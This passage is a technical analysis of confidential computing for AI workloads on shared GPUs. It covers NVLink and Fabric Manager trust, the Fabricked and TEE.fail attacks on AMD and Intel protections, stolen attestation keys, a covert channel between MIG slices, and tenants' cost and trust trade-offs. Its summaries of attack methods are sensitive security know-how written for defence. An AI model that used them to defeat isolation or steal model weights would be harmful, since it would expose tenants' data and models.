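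Until such checks exist, a tenant can avoid the problem by using a single GPU. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes announce support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. Tenants in this setup don't need NVLink.

A tenant can also take the whole server, including its switches. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires this for confidential containers that use several GPUs, so the partitions that Yin and Wang tested are not available in all of NVIDIA's confidential software. According to the Fabric Manager guide, a virtual machine that receives the switches along with its GPUs runs its own Fabric Manager. If that machine is a CVM, the tenant no longer has to trust the operator's copy, but it must still trust the switches' hardware and firmware.

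The risk is greater in systems that link many servers by NVLink, because an intruder in the switches' control software could threaten tenants across the whole group. NVIDIA explains that the operator can form a partition from any set of linked servers, and that this software configures and manages the isolation.

### A malicious host against the processor

The tenant must still trust the CPU to protect the CVM, which holds the tenant's code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker who compromises the CVM also undermines GPU-CC.

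*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host could defeat SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for CVMs. An interconnect called Infinity Fabric joins the chiplets in AMD's server processors, and the server's start-up firmware configures part of it. SEV-SNP treats that firmware as untrusted, so AMD's security processor has to catch harmful settings, but it missed some. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the start-up firmware could disable the table that guards CVMs' memory while the system reported that SEV-SNP had started normally. The attack required no physical access and no code inside the victim's CVM.

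The researchers used the flaw to switch a CVM into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read and change its memory. This took less than two milliseconds on average, and the tenant had no way to notice. They also started an altered virtual machine and, in every attempt, made its attestation report show the measurement of the original.

Schlüter and colleagues did not test a CVM with a GPU, but a host that can read the CVM's memory can read prompts before the driver encrypts them, and can probably also find the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. The GPU would still be genuine, so its attestation report would look correct.

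AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists updates released in November and December 2025 for three generations of EPYC processors. AMD rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and describes it as a threat to integrity. That understates the problem for tenants, because the researchers also showed that a host could read a confidential VM's memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the update. A tenant that doesn't trust the provider should check for itself, which it can do by refusing any attestation report with a firmware version below the minimum AMD's bulletin gives for that processor. AMD's processors derive the report-signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware should not be able to pass as new.

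AMD published the flaw in April 2026, at least four months after it released most of the updates. An operator that studied an update could therefore have learned of the flaw before its tenants did. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies, which are also the potential attackers in confidential computing, have to install the patches before the public learns of a flaw.

More flaws of this type may follow. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a second attack through AMD's interconnect and treats the two as examples of a systemic weakness. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees fail if the operator leaves on simultaneous multithreading, a common feature that runs two threads on one processor core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists updates from mid-2025 onwards, again with minimum versions for tenants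 to check. A tenant has to keep its own list of acceptable versions up to date, since a report that was acceptable last year may come from a processor with a known flaw.

No one has published an attack like Fabricked on Intel's TDX, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it publishes much of the relevant source code. They could not run the same experiments on Intel's processors because Intel does not document how those processors check the interconnect. An earlier Google review of TDX examined the threat from malicious start-up firmware and found no weakness, but it also criticised the lack of documentation.

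### Physical attacks and stolen attestation keys

An attacker with physical access can bypass protections that work against software attacks. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, which the researchers made public in October 2025. They built a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and observes the encrypted data passing between the module and the processor. Its second-hand parts cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker must also control the host's operating system kernel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

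The underlying weakness is the processors' deterministic memory encryption. Writing the same value to the same place produces the same encrypted data, so an observer who can't decrypt the memory directly can still recognise repeated values. Schlüter and colleagues note that earlier researchers had recovered neural network weights and user inputs from visible encrypted memory. For this reason, AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the host's software, but they can't hide it from a device on the memory connection.

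Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully patched Intel machines that Intel's system rated as trusted. With one stolen key, they could sign false reports that made any computer look safe, even an unprotected one. An attacker therefore doesn't have to tamper with the server that a customer rents. On AMD's processors, the researchers took a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

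The attack also defeated GPU attestation without breaking NVIDIA's keys. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without any protection while passing the checks. Normally, the driver inside a CVM sets up an encrypted session with its GPU, which lets a genuine CVM verify which GPU it is using. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the customer may be connected to an ordinary program instead of a CVM, and that program can forward any GPU report. Checking both reports together doesn't help if both signatures are valid.

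The systems they defeated included dstack, the software that Yin and Wang used to launch their CVMs. The weakness is in the processor's memory encryption, so other confidential computing software on the same hardware would have a similar problem.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms that this attack works but plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. According to The Hacker News (2025), it responded the same way to Battering RAM and WireTap, similar attacks on older memory that researchers had announced weeks earlier. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing processors.

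AMD does sometimes act on physical attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could run an attacker's code on the security processor, and AMD issued updates for it as an extra precaution. Whether a weakness is in scope therefore doesn't settle whether the manufacturer will fix it, and whether an update can fix it may matter more.

Physical attacks matter most to customers who rent from strangers. A large cloud company's data centre has guards and access controls, so an attacker would probably need help from an employee. But some blockchain networks accept any machine that presents a valid attestation report, wherever it is. A report alone can't protect those networks, because the operator has physical access to the machine.

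Some operators have responded by vouching for the location of their servers. Secret Labs, whose network was one of the targets, joined Phala and others in a group called Proof of Cloud, whose members check that each other's machines are in data centres that prevent physical access. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which customers accept only specific CPUs that they know are in secure places. Both methods make the stolen keys less useful, but they require the customer to trust more people, namely the group's members, who sell confidential computing themselves, and the companies that guard the buildings.

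### The manufacturer's keys, firmware and records

NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, certifies its identity key, publishes the expected measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. Someone who controlled all four functions could load malicious firmware and make it pass attestation. Someone who stole only the firmware signing key would find this harder, because the malicious firmware's measurements should not match the published ones.

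A faulty signature check can be as harmful as a stolen key. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check the signatures on microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a CPU. AMD's key had not leaked, but its signature no longer proved that AMD had written the code, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine with SEV-SNP. AMD rated the flaw's severity at 7.2 and issued updates for several generations of processors.

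Publishing firmware lets outsiders find such mistakes. Schlüter and colleagues used AMD's published source code to find the causes of Fabricked, whereas most of the software behind GPU-CC is closed. A tenant can't work out the correct measurements for closed firmware, so it has to accept the values NVIDIA publishes. It can at least record them and ask why if they change without a new firmware version. A public log that nobody could secretly edit would be better, because everyone could see any version made for one customer.

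Revocation works only after the manufacturer learns that somebody has stolen a key. Suppose that this takes D days, and that a tenant repeats its checks every C days. A fake server that passes just before the revocation can go unnoticed until the next check, so the tenant may be exposed for up to

D + C days.

If revocation takes 30 days and a tenant checks only at the start of a 90-day job, the exposure can last 120 days. Daily checks would reduce that to 31 days. The tenant should run these checks on its own computers, because a fake CVM would report that the checks had passed.

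Strict revocation checks can also block legitimate work. A tenant that requires a fresh answer from NVIDIA's service before starting work can't start during an outage. NVIDIA could also revoke a working GPU by mistake. A tenant can accept a recent saved answer to get through an outage, but this gives a thief a little more time before a revocation takes effect.

### Can device keys move to post-quantum signatures?

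A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most attestation systems use. Post-quantum signatures use different mathematics that should resist this attack, but existing GPUs are difficult to switch over because NVIDIA can't replace the identity key built into each chip.

A firmware update might let a GPU sign its reports with a new post-quantum key. The tenant would still need evidence that the new key belongs to a genuine GPU. If the only evidence were a certificate signed with the old key, an attacker who could forge the old key's signatures could also forge the certificate.

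NVIDIA could get around this by registering new keys while the old signatures are still secure. Each GPU would create a post-quantum key, prove its identity with the old one, and receive a new certificate that NVIDIA signs with a post-quantum key of its own. The GPU would have to derive the new key from a secret that an attacker could not calculate by breaking the old key. It would also have to recreate the key after every reset.

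The GPU's start-up code may be a bigger obstacle. If that code is fixed in the chip and can check only older signatures, anyone who can forge those signatures could load malicious firmware that misuses the new key. Fixing this would require new hardware. It is unclear whether current Hopper and Blackwell GPUs could support the change.

Encrypted traffic may need attention sooner than signatures do, because an operator can record the traffic now and decrypt it years later if the key exchange between the driver and the GPU is eventually broken. This matters for tenants whose models or prompts will still be sensitive by then. A forged report, by contrast, can deceive only a tenant that checks it after forgery becomes possible. The key exchange is probably easier to update than the identity key, because the driver and the GPU create new keys for each session.

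### Availability

No current scheme guarantees availability, and linked GPUs add more ways to lose it. The operator can deactivate a partition or reset a switch, and an accident can have the same effect. If the Fabric Manager's service machine crashes, tenants already running can usually continue, but new ones can't start until the operator restarts the machine. That restart may disrupt the running tenants.

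A second supplier helps with outages but makes secrecy harder. If two operators are each unavailable 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will be unavailable only 0.01% of the time. But the tenant has to release its model's key to CVMs at both. If each has a 2% chance of a breach that exposes the model, and these chances are also independent, the tenant's total risk rises to

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 3.96%.

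The tenant can reduce this risk by keeping only an encrypted copy of the model at the second operator and releasing the key if the first operator fails, but recovery then takes longer. Two operators that both use NVIDIA's GPUs also share some risks, such as a firmware flaw or an outage of NVIDIA's attestation service.

### Who must the tenant trust, and for what?

The table compares four arrangements. The TDISP column assumes a device that protects individual slices as the standard intends.

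| Who or what | Ordinary SR-IOV | GPU-CC with one GPU | TDISP with one slice | GPU-CC with several linked GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's host software, including any PF driver | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Availability | Availability | Availability |
| The Fabric Manager | Links between GPUs, if the tenant uses them | Nothing | Nothing, if the slice uses no links | Correct routing and working links; the tenant may be able to run it on a whole server |
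| The CPU's maker | Separation between virtual machines | Protection of the CVM, and honest attestation | Protection of the CVM, and honest attestation | Protection of the CVM, and honest attestation |
| The accelerator's maker | Separation between slices | Closing the GPU to the host, and honest attestation | Closing the slice to the PF driver and to neighbours, and honest attestation | Closing each GPU to the host, encrypting the links, and honest attestation |
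| People with physical access | Confidentiality, integrity and availability | Not tapping memory or stealing attestation keys; availability | Not tapping memory or stealing attestation keys; availability | Not tapping memory or stealing attestation keys; availability |
| Other tenants | Not exploiting side channels between slices | Nothing on the GPU itself | Not exploiting side channels between slices | Not exploiting side channels through shared switches |

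## Which arrangement suits which AI workload?

A shared slice is reasonable for teams that already trust the same administrators. A tenant that must keep secrets from its neighbours should rent a whole GPU, and one that must keep secrets from the operator also needs GPU-CC. If a model is valuable enough that someone might bribe an employee or break into a data centre to steal it, its owner also needs good reason to trust whoever guards the servers.

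### What a tenant stands to lose

On an ordinary slice, an unfaithful controller threatens everything the tenant values. A neighbour threatens much less unless it breaks the isolation.

| What the tenant could lose | What an unfaithful controller could do | What another tenant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy them from the slice or the host's memory | Identify the model; copy the weights only if the isolation fails |
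| Prompts and outputs | Read them all | Estimate their length; read them only if the isolation fails |
| Training data | Copy each batch as it passes through the server | Learn when training runs; read the data only if the isolation fails |
| Correct results | Alter the answers or swap in a cheaper model | Corrupt the model by flipping bits, on some cards |
| Time | Slow, reset or remove the slice | Slow the job, or crash the GPU on some cards |

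An attacker who copies a model's weights keeps them after losing access, so an hour-long lapse in protection can be as bad as a year-long one. Prompts leak only while the intruder has access, so quick detection helps more with prompts than with weights. Training data usually sits in storage as well, and protecting the GPU achieves little if the operator can read that storage.

Wrong results are hard to notice because they can look correct. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. A smaller tenant can send test prompts to its rented model and compare the answers with those from its own copy. This would reveal a crude substitution, but a hostile controller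 might recognise the tests and answer only those correctly.

The owner of the model and the owner of the prompts are often different parties. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the model owner, the data owner and the service provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. A hospital that sends records to a start-up's model therefore has to consider both the start-up and the cloud provider as possible attackers. It can check the start-up's serving program only if it can read the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. The best way to confirm this is with a reproducible build, which produces an identical program whenever anyone compiles the same source.

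### What providers say they do

The *Security Model* from Cohere, a language model developer, describes an encrypted service designed to protect prompts and answers even from the server operator. The customer's software checks an attestation report before it sends any data. It then encrypts each prompt with keys generated inside the protected environment, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Cohere acknowledges that side-channel and physical attacks remain possible.

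Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of confidential computing. When a cloud combines an Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, the attestation evidence comes from the chipmakers, not the cloud company. With Amazon's Nitro System, by contrast, Amazon both designs the protection and runs the servers. Amazon says the design gives its operators no access to customers' data, and repeats this guarantee in its service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the claim in 2023, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that outsiders generally find such restrictions hard to verify. A Nitro enclave, Amazon's protected environment, gets its attestation document from Amazon's hypervisor, so the document helps a customer who fears a rogue employee much more than one who distrusts Amazon itself.

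Google's Private AI Compute processes requests from phones on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Google protects the CPU side with AMD's technology but describes its TPU platform only as "comparable to a typical TEE". The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists further measures, including a ban on staff logging in to the TPU platform and running commands (shell access).

Google also paid for an outside review, NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), which covers the system's architecture and selected components. The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses, which could identify a user under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users adds noise. The review is useful evidence about the design, but it can't show that the same software is still running a year later.

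Apple divides control between itself and Google. In June 2026, it announced that it would run some of its private AI service on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Google operates the servers, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple counts the host's operating system and firmware among the things users must trust, rather than relying on confidential computing alone to keep the host out, and it plans to open the software to inspection. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host's software for this purpose.

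Two of Apple's measures address stolen attestation keys and tampered hardware. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components, so a thief with one manufacturer's key should still fail the check. In June, however, Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so the announcement alone doesn't show that all of them are working.

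Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes an early design for accelerators that don't fully support confidential computing. A small loader program in its own virtual machine decrypts the weights and prompts and sends them to the accelerator. The rest of the serving software handles only encrypted data, so engineers can change it often without weakening the protection. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for the hypervisor and physical security. The attestation goes to a key server, not to Claude's users, although Anthropic was exploring key servers run by outside parties.

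| Arrangement | Controller | Evidence for outsiders | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU | The cloud company | Attestation from the CPU's and GPU's makers | Closed firmware; physical security |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon | Service terms; a 2023 review; Amazon's own attestation | Amazon's hardware and hypervisor |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google | A technical brief; a 2025 review | The TPU platform; changes since the review |
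| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Google for the servers, Apple for the software | Attestation; published software; access for researchers | Apple's approvals; the accuracy of the ledger; physical security |
| Anthropic's loader (early design) | The cloud provider | A published design | The hypervisor; physical security; Anthropic's key server |

### Model weights on another company's servers

In the blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argues that an AI company's weights can be no more secure than its cloud providers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Habryka argues that this promise should cover such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude.

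Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud. Staff also pointed out that the policy excludes "sophisticated insiders", people who have or can request access to systems that process weights. One of them read this as covering people at cloud companies with authorised access to the weights, and thought there were few such people. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people could reach the machines, authorised or not, and thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Habryka saw only about a 6% chance that one of the three clouds would consider an attempted theft worthwhile within a year. Neither side published evidence on whether a cloud company could extract the weights. A customer reading a security policy should therefore check whether it counts the cloud operator as an attacker, which may depend on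 how the policy defines a single term.

The research institute RAND set a stricter standard in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report defines five security levels, with the top two covering attackers up to the most capable states. At those levels, it strongly recommends confidential computing when available, with three conditions. The protected environment must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must be created and kept inside it, and auditors must have checked and signed the code that runs there. Current GPU-CC servers appear not to meet the first condition, because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their processors' guarantees.

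The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology adds significant protection but has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

Encrypted weights are only as safe as their key, which the developer can keep in three places:

- The cloud's own key service is the most convenient. However, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company might be able to do the same.
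- A key server on the developer's own premises avoids this problem, but the developer has to secure it and make it check attestation reports correctly.
- A key service inside the protected environment never exposes the key and meets RAND's condition, but it is difficult to build because the key has to survive restarts.

In the first two arrangements, the developer should also withdraw old versions of its serving software's access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, obtain the key legitimately and use the flaw to steal the weights.

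The controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report include a second employee's approval for access to weights and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. These mainly stop outsiders and Anthropic's own staff, not a cloud company that controls the host. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but chose two other security projects. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data-centre and platform security as it expanded its own data centres and its use of bare-metal servers. A developer that owns the data centre controls the devices itself, so it no longer has to defend its weights from an outside operator, but it still has to defend them from its own employees.

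### Four choices compared

| Choice | Protection from other tenants | Protection from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Shared slice: a container on a common host | Good memory separation under MIG; side channels remain, and a container escape exposes everyone | None |
| Slice in its own virtual machine | Contains most container escapes; side channels and flaws in the vGPU manager or firmware remain | None on most current products |
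| Whole GPU, passed through to a virtual machine | No neighbour on the GPU; flaws in the hypervisor remain | None |
| Whole GPU with GPU-CC | As above, and an intruder on the host can't directly read the tenant's data | Strong against software on the host, weak against physical attacks; no guarantee of service |

GPU-CC can therefore be worthwhile even for a tenant that fully trusts its operator, because it also limits what another tenant can reach after breaking into the host.

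### Paying for a whole GPU when one seventh would do

Suppose a cloud charges $3.50 an hour for a whole GPU and $0.50 for a MIG slice with one seventh of the compute. A service that runs all year (8,760 hours) would cost $30,660 on the whole GPU and $4,380 on the slice, so the extra isolation would cost $26,280 a year.

Whether this is good value depends on the harm it prevents. If a leak would cost the tenant L dollars, and the whole GPU reduces the yearly chance of a leak by d, the tenant should pay when

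d × L > $26,280.

If a leak would cost $5 million, reducing its chance by just over half a percentage point is enough. If it would cost $100,000, the chance would have to fall by more than 26 percentage points, so the slice is probably the better choice.

Work with a definite end, such as fine-tuning a model or processing a set of documents, may cost much less to isolate than the sevenfold difference in hourly price suggests. A job that takes seven hours on the slice costs $3.50. On the whole GPU, it costs the same if it runs seven times as fast and finishes in one hour, or about $6.13 if it runs only four times as fast. The full sevenfold difference applies only to services that have to stay available while mostly idle.

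The serving slowdown of roughly 13–27% under GPU-CC also affects tenants unequally. A tenant that needs one seventh of a GPU can absorb it with spare capacity. A company that keeps 100 GPUs busy would need about 115 to 137 to do the same work, which adds between $460,000 and $1.1 million a year at the assumed price.

### A team inside one company

Seven teams that each run a small model on the company's own server can usually share one GPU through MIG. At the assumed price, this saves about $184,000 a year compared with giving each team its own GPU. The company's administrators can often read the teams' data anyway, so hiding the slices from them would add little protection.

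A team that runs outside code, such as unchecked container images, should have its own virtual machine, preferably on a separate server. The same applies to a team with payroll or legal records that the other teams must not see.

The company could instead run one serving program for all the teams, but that program then has to keep their prompts apart. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLMs in Cloud* that sharing KV caches between tenants can leak prompts. Giving each team its own cache avoids this, though the GPU then has to process some identical text more than once.

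### A start-up renting from a small cloud

A start-up that serves an open model to the public and handles no confidential prompts can reasonably use a MIG slice. A start-up with valuable weights of its own should instead rent a whole GPU passed through to its virtual machine, with the IOMMU and error correction turned on.

A fine-tuned model may be easier to steal than its size suggests, because fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes to an open model's weights. If we assume the adapter is 50 MB, malicious code in the start-up's slice could send it to a neighbour in about three days through the covert channel between MIG slices on an H100, even though that channel carries only 1.57 kilobits per second.

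If customers send confidential prompts, the start-up also needs GPU-CC, with the keys held by a different company. A small cloud may rent space in someone else's building, so the start-up should ask who can physically reach the server. If the cloud can't offer GPU-CC or say who has physical access, the start-up should process those prompts elsewhere, even at a higher price. It should also keep a copy of its model and settings outside that cloud.

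### A developer with valuable weights

A developer that places its best model on another company's hardware should take whole servers, including their NVLink switches, so that no other tenants share them and the developer can run its own Fabric Manager. The developer's key server should release the model's decryption key only after checking the CPU, the GPUs and their firmware versions, and should accept only processors that the developer knows are in a guarded building.

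The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. If the weights were a terabyte and the limit were 10 MB per second, copying them would take about 28 hours, which would give the developer time to notice. This limit works against an intruder in the developer's own software, but a host that defeated GPU-CC could copy the weights by another route.

These measures make theft much harder but don't eliminate the risk of physical attack. If the operator is also a competitor, or a hostile state might want the model, the developer should keep its most valuable weights in a building it controls and put a less valuable model on the rented servers.

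### What to ask the operator

A promise that staff can't log in to a tenant's machine covers only part of the operator's access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that operators can also shut down, duplicate or reconfigure machines and change security policies through the control plane, which is their set of administrative interfaces. The tenant should ask about both kinds of access.

| Question | An answer that counts as evidence | An answer that doesn't |
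|---|---|---|
| Who can reset my device, and whose work would stop? | A test that resets one slice while its neighbours keep working; a record of past resets and their causes | "Resets are rare" |
| Who erases my data, and when? | With GPU-CC, an attestation report that shows the mode is on; otherwise, a test that fills the memory with a pattern, erases it and searches for remains | "We delete all data when you leave" |
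| Can you copy or move my slice, and who can read the copy? | Technical documents showing that the product can't save a slice, or that it encrypts the copy with a key the operator doesn't have | "We would move you only for maintenance" |
| How soon do you install security fixes? | Firmware versions in the attestation report; for other software, dated records of when the operator fixed specific flaws | "We follow industry best practice" |
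| What can your administrators see or change? | Attestation that the tenant checks itself; a recent outside review of both login access and the control plane, with the versions tested | "Our staff never look at customer data" |

The most useful evidence is the kind a tenant can check directly, because the tenant can repeat the check after every update. A review or test by someone else is weaker and loses value as the operator changes its systems. A contract doesn't prevent misuse, but it can require the operator to report resets, moves and emergency access, and to pay compensation if it breaks its promises.
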